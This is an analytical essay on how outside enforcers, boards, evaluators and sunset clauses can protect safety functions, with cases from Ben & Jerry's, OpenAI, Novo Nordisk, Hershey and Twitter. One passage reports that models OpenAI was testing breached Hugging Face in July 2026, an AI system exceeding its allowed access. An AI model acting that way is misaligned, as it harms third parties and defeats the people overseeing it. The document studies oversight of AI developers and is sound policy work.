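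Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in civil rights, economic equity and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation, according to Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

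The board formally survives, and Ben & Jerry's *How We're Structured* still presents it as independent and "empowered to protect and defend" the mission. But it had no independent members for about seven months, and the new ones took office after the parent company had shown that it could change the membership rules. They may prove less compliant than Cohen fears. The clearest evidence would be if they blocked a decision that Magnum wanted.

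### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI's self-appointing nonprofit board had much more power than Ben & Jerry's board, because it controlled the whole business. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They were the AI researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, and Ilya Sutskever. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest.

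The board had the legal power to do this. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion, but it learned of the decision only minutes beforehand and had no vote that could reverse it.

But Microsoft could offer Altman, Brockman and their colleagues jobs in a new research group, so OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave without giving up their work. On Monday about 700 of 770 employees signed a letter saying they would move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The directors had no way to replace nearly everyone who knew how to build and run the company's models.

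Staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee with $2 million of shares to sell would have lost most of that if the company collapsed. Thrive, other investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

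That was a possible reading of the nonprofit's duties, but Microsoft's offer to hire the staff weakened it in practice. If they had moved, many of the same people would have built similar models at a company with no nonprofit board above it. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He thought an inexperienced board had rushed the process. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, but by Monday he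 had signed their letter himself.

His account suggests that the board failed partly because it was unprepared. The directors had collected reasons for dismissing Altman but gave staff almost none of them. They named Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later, after she had joined the effort to bring Altman back. A board with a willing successor, a detailed public explanation and some support among senior researchers might have held out longer, though it would have faced the same offer from Microsoft.

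In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a review that its new directors had commissioned from a law firm. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If the review was right, the old directors were defending their ability to oversee Altman, which a safety function needs, but had not stopped a particular danger.

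The board kept its legal powers, but its membership changed. The new members could also choose their own successors, so the rule that had protected Toner and McCauley from investors now protected their replacements.

### Do guardians do too much or too little?

Fried and Reiter see the two crises as examples of "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Guardians answer to nobody, and a company cannot easily reward them for serving a goal such as benefiting humanity, because progress toward it is hard to measure. They may therefore take drastic action without bearing the consequences. At Ben & Jerry's, such action strengthened Zinger's position. At OpenAI, it nearly destroyed the company, and some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors.

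*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that guardians will do too little. It builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why public companies drop their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers $110 a share for a company trading at $100 and plans to close its safety programme. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might give up $5,000 to save the programme if the decision were hers alone, but if her shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, resisting is worth 50 cents to her. She and others like her therefore sell. Directors who foresee this may close the programme themselves to keep the bidder away.

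OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' power partly to escape this pressure. The note argues that they left themselves exposed to "superstakeholders", people and companies whose work or resources are essential and who also hold a large claim on future profits. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft fit the description. The note also finds that enforcement of the Anthropic trustees' duties is biased, because shareholders, who can enforce them, may have reason to sue trustees who cost the company money but little reason to sue those who allow a profitable and unsafe strategy.

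The two arguments can both be right. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors acted drastically, as Fried and Reiter fear, and then superstakeholders forced them to back down. Later directors may have learned from this to avoid confrontation, which would produce the drift the note predicts. The arguments differ more in their remedies. Fried and Reiter favour a failsafe like Anthropic's, which lets enough shareholders override the guardians. On the note's reasoning, the first question is who holds equity, because a failsafe gives more power to people who already have a financial reason to resist the mission.

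### What three companies can show

Fried and Reiter stress that both companies whose investors had no failsafe suffered public meltdowns. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate. If 40 per cent of such boards failed, two chosen at random would both fail 16 per cent of the time. Anthropic adds little evidence so far, because its trust has not publicly fought its investors. The two companies that had meltdowns also differ greatly. Ben & Jerry's board shared power with a single owner and worked for two decades, while OpenAI's board controlled the whole company and faced its crisis four years after taking on investors.

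The evidence of harm to investors is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the Israel announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same period. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022 after a failed attempt to buy a large consumer health business, so the ice cream dispute was at most one reason for his retirement. OpenAI's investors faced a serious risk, but within a year a new funding round valued the company at $157 billion.

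Some investors also think that weakening Ben & Jerry's independent board was the costly mistake. In Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026), a research director at NorthStar, a Magnum investor, says that the social mission "is the brand equity". BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that a group of Magnum shareholders asked how the company would preserve the board's independence.

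The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission is stronger for the Israel decision than for the board's whole history. Zinger ended up with better rights than before, but a fair account would also include the factory that stayed open, 20 years of campaigning and the payments the directors won in the 2022 settlement. The claim also fits OpenAI, where the failed dismissal deprived the Superalignment team of its most influential supporter. Whether the failed dismissal made AI in general more dangerous depends on what the departing researchers do at their new companies.

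Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a confidential arbitration related to a dispute covered in the paper. He does not name the dispute or the side that called him. His role does not invalidate the argument, since most of it rests on public documents, but it is a reason to check the paper's characterisations of Ben & Jerry's directors against the directors' own filings.

Fried and Reiter also argue that a rival without guardians may take up whatever dangerous project the guardians turn down. A self-appointing board could then do its job perfectly and make the public little safer. This argument does not depend on either crisis, and it resembles Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment. The argument is weaker when the danger comes mainly from the company's own actions, such as poor security around a model that no rival can match.

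### Companies owned by foundations

Many European companies have been owned for decades by enterprise foundations, whose boards usually choose most of their own successors. A founder gives shares in the company to the foundation, which has no owners of its own.

| Company | Who holds control | Investors with other interests | Hardest public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors, over mission and brand only | Unilever, then Magnum | Parent emptied the board in 2025–26 |
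| OpenAI in 2023 | Nonprofit's directors | Microsoft, investment funds and staff | Board reversed its decision within five days |
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation with about 77% of votes | Public shareholders | Foundation replaced most of the board in 2025 |
| Bosch | Trust with about 93% of votes | Very few; the founder's family has a small stake | No comparable public fight |
| Hershey | Trust with about 80% of votes | Public shareholders | State stopped the trust from selling in 2002 |

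Advocates of this structure often cite research on Danish companies by Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and colleagues. Thomsen and his colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10 per cent of others. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because founders usually give foundations companies that are already large and profitable. The figures also measure only survival, and a company can survive after abandoning its founder's principles.

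At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the shares but has no votes, while a separate trust holds most of the votes and almost none of the shares. The people who control Bosch therefore do not depend on its dividends to fund charitable work. This arrangement would reduce the temptation, described earlier for OpenAI's Foundation, to give up control in exchange for a larger charitable budget.

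The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 per cent of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but holds about 77 per cent of the votes. In October 2025, after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded faster and broader changes to the board. The company's chair, Helge Lund, wanted some new members but more continuity. Lund and six other directors agreed to leave, and in November the foundation used its votes to elect its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company too.

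The episode shows how fast a self-appointing owner can act when it has clear voting control, which the directors of Ben & Jerry's never had. But the foundation was trying to improve commercial performance, so other investors had much less reason to resist it than if it had asked the company to give up sales. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey from their group of three for this reason. The change also left one person leading both the company and its main overseer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that research on foundation-owned companies suggests some separation between the two helps keep commercial motives from taking over.

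A trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children holds most of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey. In July 2002, its trustees announced a plan to sell the trust's stake, which would have given up that control. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. The attorney general of Pennsylvania, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would harm the local community, and a court temporarily blocked it. The trustees then abandoned the plan, and most of them soon left the board.

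The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and argued that the school would have benefited from spreading its investments. An outsider who can correct a self-appointing board can therefore make mistakes too, or act for political reasons. Still, the attorney general's intervention kept the trust in control and left the trustees free to run it. A designer could likewise let an outside body veto any surrender of the guardians' control, but not choose the guardians or direct their other decisions.

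## Who can enforce the safeguard from outside

Pennsylvania's attorney general could stop the Hershey sale because state law already gave that office authority to supervise charities. Most safeguards have no such outside enforcer. A hostile leader who replaces the directors, the head of safety and the senior staff has usually removed everyone with authority to object, so a designer needs to choose an outsider who can still enforce the safeguard.

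To enforce the safeguard, an outsider needs to know what is happening inside the organisation, have a legal right to intervene, and want to use that right. Few candidates meet all three conditions.

| Enforcer | Knowledge | Legal right | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Little, without subpoenas or agreed reports | Strong over charities and deceived consumers | Duty and re-election, but many other cases compete for attention |
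| Federal regulator | Can demand records and testimony | Strong where a statute or an existing order applies | Depends heavily on the president |
| Court | Only what the parties present | Can issue binding orders | Cannot start a case |
| Current or former staff | Usually the best | Some protection from retaliation, but rarely a right to stop anything | Conscience, sometimes a reward, against the risk to a career |
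| Outside evaluator | Good, within the access agreed | Whatever the contract grants | Reputation, against the wish to keep access |

The people who know most can do least, so a good design connects them to someone with legal power.

### Choosing who can sue

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case largely because they had no right to sue on the company's behalf. Founders can settle much of the question of who will have standing in advance, because it often depends on the legal form they choose.

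The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", but an ordinary person cannot sue. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. OpenAI's original restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that only shareholders could then have acted if the business had grossly disregarded the mission. Keeping a charity in control therefore preserved the charity's votes and also the standing of the attorneys general, whose oversight would shrink if the nonprofit ever gave up its special shares.

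When only one or two officials can enforce a safeguard, everyone else has to petition them. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, has urged the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. The coalition cannot enforce Bonta's agreement with OpenAI.

Some American laws let a wider range of people sue. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, usually after giving the government 60 days' notice. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the government and usually keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. Founders could create a narrower right by making a university or another charity a party to the contract that protects the safety function. Giving more parties the right to sue makes it more likely that somebody will act, but also that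 a rival or a publicity seeker will challenge a sound decision. Two or three named bodies are probably better than a single official or the whole public.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

A memorandum between OpenAI's nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The most important terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee oversees how the whole group develops and releases its models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so a chief executive cannot get around the committee by loosening them. A separate contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney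 general must receive a copy of that contract and of any material amendment.

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot be a director of the company. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get. This lets the chair follow the company's plans without sharing the directors' duty to consider shareholders in most decisions.

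The memorandum also gives the state regular access to information. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least annually.

The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to any of four changes: a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

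The three weeks' notice owed to California's attorney general is better protection than the 30 days' notice owed to Congress when inspectors general are dismissed, though it doesn't include a veto. When Congress wasn't given its notice, the dismissed officials had to sue, whereas the attorney general can go to court directly. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. It sets no fine for a breach, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for an order or some other remedy.

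A hostile leader could still do a lot of damage without triggering the 21-day rule. The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no notice period for that warning. It also sets no minimum for the committee's membership, staff or number of meetings. The nonprofit's directors could fill the committee with people who approve everything, without changing its authority. The attorneys general could argue that those directors had breached their duty to the mission, but they would have to notice the problem and prove the breach.

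### The committee's record so far

The best evidence that the committee affects decisions comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that on many other occasions its requests for information before a final review had held up a release. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, also records his statement that nobody had pushed back. By his account, the committee has changed decisions, but under leaders who accepted its authority. The public knows of no case in which it insisted on a halt that the chief executive opposed. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the two delays or their length, so they could have been anything from a two-day wait for a test result to three months spent fixing a dangerous flaw.

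The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but the public still does not know what the committee's members had been told before the breach.

In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were mixed or undecided. The campaign had opposed the restructuring, so it may judge OpenAI harshly. Even so, the eight presumptions show how little a determined outsider can check.

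The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the nonprofit's announced hires worked on grants and general operations. The memorandum requires the company to provide whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about this. But when the campaign wrote, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so a request for more staff would have gone mostly to the same people who made it. By the campaign's count, six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

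OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the nonprofit Foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, put less weight on the nonprofit's safety role at the trial, where he said that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, so he was not denying the committee's powers. A committee can supervise research without doing any, but it needs someone with time to read the results.

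OpenAI met its deadline for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards, and notes that it came about six weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which a strict reader might take to mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version requires only two directors without seats on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

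In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's two delays do not meet that standard, because outsiders know of them only from Kolter's testimony.

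The annual report could provide better evidence, but OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026. The memorandum sets no date for the first report. If it was due a year after the restructuring, the deadline was late October, and it is unclear whether OpenAI published it by then.

### What the attorneys general did after the breach

Several states acted within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. In early August, a group including the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI. The states demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI promised to send its technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24.

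California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware followed with a subpoena, a year after it had cleared the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

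A subpoena matters because a company can decline a request. U.S. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents. OpenAI referred him to its own publications and to a study by outside evaluators, and he complained that it had not released the logs.

The lawsuit does not show that the 2025 agreement works. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports allegations of public nuisance and deceptive claims about safety. A state can make such allegations against companies that have never signed an agreement with it. Alabama had no agreement and issued its subpoena a month before California did. The agreements should be most useful before harm occurs, through the meetings, the notices and the committee's approval right. But the content of the meetings is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether either office received a useful warning.

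The attorneys general also need people who can understand what a company tells them. Delaware's review of the restructuring relied on outside lawyers and a financial adviser, who were better suited to valuing the nonprofit's stake than to judging whether a test environment was secure. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme, which could help. The incentives are harder to fix, because an elected official gets publicity from suing after a famous accident but almost none from a careful quarterly meeting that prevents one.

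### Twitter after Musk's takeover

Twitter shows what can happen when a hostile owner takes over a company that is already under a regulator's order. In 2011 the company settled FTC charges that it had failed to protect users' personal information. In May 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking that settlement by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security. That was 150 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A new order required the company to run a privacy and security programme, review the risks of new products and hire an independent assessor.

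Musk bought Twitter that October. On November 10 the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers would have to certify their own compliance with the order. The FTC said publicly that it was following events with deep concern, then demanded documents and questioned former staff. The former staff said that layoffs had left nobody responsible for parts of the privacy and security programme, and that the company had launched a new paid subscription without its usual review.

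One of the most serious incidents began in late 2022, when Musk told staff to give outside writers unlimited access to the company's systems for articles about its past decisions. Security employees thought this could violate the order, so they had staff retrieve material for the writers instead of giving them direct access. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, described the incident in a February 2024 letter to Congress and concluded that the employees had protected users' private information despite Musk's instruction.

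The order changed what happened inside the company even though its senior guardians had left. It gave the remaining employees a legal reason to resist the new owner's instruction, like the ministers in Spinoza's version of the Ulysses story. An internal policy would have given them much weaker support, since Musk could have changed it immediately. The protection also depended on a few experienced employees who stayed after the layoffs and were willing to risk their jobs. Khan, however, had an interest in presenting the investigation as justified, because she was answering Republican critics who accused the FTC of harassing Musk.

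The company, by then called X, asked a federal court in July 2023 to end or loosen the order. It accused the FTC of bias and of pressing the independent assessor, Ernst & Young, to reach negative findings. A magistrate judge refused the request that November. The order is set to last until 2042. The FTC has said little publicly about X's compliance since Khan's letter, so it is hard to tell whether the order, though formally in force, still affects the company's decisions.

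### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that these groups will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

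| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each group | A legal right to the bank's records |
| Publication | Independent | Independent | Examination reports are normally confidential |
| Company's control over the text | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | None |
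| Power to order changes | None | None | The examiners' agency can issue binding orders |
| Who can end the arrangement | No US law obliges Anthropic to continue it | No US law obliges OpenAI to continue it | The bank cannot |

AI companies' evaluators therefore have less legal power than bank examiners, although they have more freedom to publish. This arrangement suits leaders who want scrutiny, but a chief executive who does not want it could narrow the scope of the evaluation, let the contract expire, or define "confidential" so broadly that a report loses its most useful findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, which shows how much depends on the terms a company is willing to offer.

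The evaluators also have mixed motives. Their reputation depends on finding real problems, but a group that has spent months gaining access may hesitate to publish something that would make it lose that access. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and disputes, which should reduce some of these pressures. Having four groups also helps, because a company would find it harder to explain removing the only one that criticised it.

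A stronger contract would let evaluators say publicly that the company had restricted or ended their access, and why. It would limit how long the company could delay publication and let someone outside management decide disputes over redactions. It would also give evaluators the right to report serious problems to an attorney general without waiting for publication. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could appoint the evaluators and require the company to get its consent before dismissing them. This would give the committee the expert help it appears to lack, and evaluators would have the backing of a body that can halt a release.

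### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees often know about a problem months before anyone outside does. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told federal agencies that the company had been breaking its 2011 settlement for years. The law protects some reports like this better than others.

SB 53 protects employees of large AI developers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act does not cover contractors, and an engineer in an ordinary product team may have to rely on California's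 general law on reporting illegal conduct.

Federal securities law also protects whistleblowers and can reward them. If a person's information leads to penalties above $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay that person between 10 and 30 per cent of the amount collected. A safety researcher could use this route if a company misled investors about a serious risk, and Anthropic's staff have more occasions to use it because the company is listed on the stock market. The commission also forbids agreements that stop people from reporting to it. In July 2024 people from OpenAI asked it to investigate the company's restrictive contracts.

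Hollowing out a safety function is often legal, however. A chief executive who cuts testing time from six weeks to one may not have broken a law or created a danger that an employee could prove, so an employee who reveals the cut may have little protection. Founders can fill this gap with contracts that allow staff to tell a named outsider, such as the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, about any cut in a safety function's people, budget or access. They should also ban exit agreements that punish criticism, because former employees are often the only informed people a hostile leader can no longer fire.

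### When the enforcer turns hostile

An outside enforcer also has leaders, and they may not want to enforce the safeguard. Since the *Slaughter* decision in June 2026, the president has been able to dismiss any FTC commissioner who pursues a case he dislikes. Musk was among the largest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign and worked in his administration in 2025. Even if X has received no favour, an order has a weakness when its only enforcer answers to one politician.

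Regulators under political control sometimes still act. In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. At about the same time, AI developers were starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework laid out by the president (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). An administration can favour voluntary rules and still investigate particular companies, which makes federal enforcement hard to predict and lets a president press companies that have displeased him.

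OpenAI's agreements depend less on any single politician because voters in California and Delaware elect their own attorneys general. If each state had a 30 per cent chance of electing someone unwilling to enforce the terms, and the two results were unrelated, there would be a 9 per cent chance that both attorneys general would be unwilling. The real chance is probably higher, because the same companies can lobby both offices and the same national mood affects both elections. The agreements also rest largely on charity law, so a federal statute overriding state rules on AI might not affect them.

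A later attorney general could still agree with OpenAI to end California's memorandum, and nothing in it requires a judge to approve. The office could also keep the agreement but stop using it, which would attract less attention. It could hold brief meetings, accept whatever a notice said and never hire an expert. Enforcement can be weakened this way, just as any safety team can, and EyesOnOpenAI could do little about it beyond writing another letter.

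A stronger agreement would require the attorney general to publish a short statement each year on whether the company had complied. If the office failed to answer a formal complaint within 60 days, a named charity could take the complaint to court, much as private citizens can under the Clean Air Act. The parties could also have asked a court to adopt the terms as a court order, so that ending them would require a judge's approval. Judges often approve requests that both sides support, but a request to end the terms would be public, and opponents would have time to object.

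## Expiry dates, review dates and the right to change course

California's agreement with OpenAI continues until both sides agree to end it. Many legal safeguards instead have a sunset clause, so they expire unless someone renews them. Opponents of such a safeguard only have to block the vote to renew it, whereas they would have to win a vote to repeal a permanent one.

When several parties must agree to change a law, a safeguard that expires is less likely to survive than a permanent one with the same support. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of favouring the safeguard. Opponents can repeal a permanent version only if all three oppose it, which has a 0.8 per cent chance, while supporters can renew an expiring version only if all three favour it, which has a 51 per cent chance. Inside a company, a chief executive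 who sets the board's agenda can let a safeguard expire by leaving its renewal off the agenda.

An expiry date protects the public when it ends permission to do something dangerous. An AI company could let its safety board approve the internal use of a powerful model for six months at a time. If a hostile chief executive then kept the board from meeting, the approval would run out and staff would have to stop using the model. If the six-month limit applied to the board itself, the chief executive could get rid of the board by blocking its renewal.

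### Two safeguards that Congress let expire

Congress created the independent counsel in 1978, after Watergate, so that a prosecutor chosen by judges could investigate senior officials whom the Justice Department might want to protect. The attorney general could dismiss the prosecutor only for cause. The law expired about every five years unless Congress renewed it. In 1992 Republicans, angry about a long investigation of Reagan administration officials, blocked its renewal. Congress revived it in June 1994, when the House approved the final text by 317 votes to 105.

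An independent counsel, Kenneth Starr, then investigated President Clinton, who was impeached and acquitted. By 1999 both parties had suffered from the law. Starr and Clinton's attorney general, Janet Reno, both advised Congress to let it expire. It lapsed on June 30, 1999, without either chamber voting on a renewal.

The critics reasonably objected that an independent counsel had one target, almost no limit on spending and no other cases competing for attention. The expiry date let Congress act on two decades of experience and spared members a vote to abolish a check on presidents. The Justice Department replaced the law with its own regulations, under which the attorney general chooses a special counsel. A later attorney general can rescind those regulations, so the safeguard now has a weaker legal basis.

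The federal ban on assault weapons had much more support when it expired. It covered certain semi-automatic guns and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House passed it 216 to 214 in May 1994, after its supporters accepted a ten-year limit to help win votes. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the amended bill 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one, and the ban ended on September 13, 2004.

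To repeal a permanent ban, opponents would have needed to get a bill through the Senate and past Bush, so the ban would probably have survived 2004. Because it expired, its supporters have needed to pass a new one instead. The Senate rejected a new ban by 60 votes to 40 in 2013, and the House passed one by 217 to 213 in 2022, but the Senate never voted on it. However, a sunset clause is sometimes needed to pass a safeguard at all, and a permanent ban might have failed in 1994, when two more opponents would have defeated it.

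It was also unclear whether the ban worked. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper and colleagues judged that renewing it would have small effects on gun violence at best. In theory, an expiry date forces lawmakers to consider such evidence, but the House let the ban lapse without debating its renewal.

### A popular law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share warnings about cyberattacks with the government or one another. Congress set it to expire after ten years. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, 2026, *Congress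 Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). In September, Congress used a stopgap funding bill to move the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Almost nobody opposes the cyber information-sharing law. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups and senior Trump administration officials want a long extension. A House committee approved one unanimously. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. He will accept a long extension only with an amendment barring officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). His demand comes from a dispute with the federal cybersecurity agency. Tews (2025),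 in *Will Congress Allow One of the Nation's Critical Cybersecurity Laws to Lapse?*, blames the delay on politicians confusing the agency with the law, because both are called CISA.

A renewal date gives power to people who do not object to the safeguard but want something else. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate's version omits the extension. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Congress still had no agreement on the year-end funding package on December 7, four days before the deadline.

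The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from taking part. A safety team would probably cope less well with three deadlines in a year, because its best people could find other jobs before each one.

### An expiry date on a surveillance power

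Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant. Supporters say Section 702 has saved lives, and the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

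Congress enacted the Section 702 surveillance power in 2008 and has set an expiry date at each renewal. Critics have used those dates to win concessions. In April 2024 the House renewed it by 273 votes to 147 and the Senate by 60 to 34, but for only two years. The renewal came with more than 50 reforms, according to House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*. Among other things, it wrote into law the FBI's internal approval rules for searches about Americans. Those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Part of the fall came before the new law, and CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what such numbers show.

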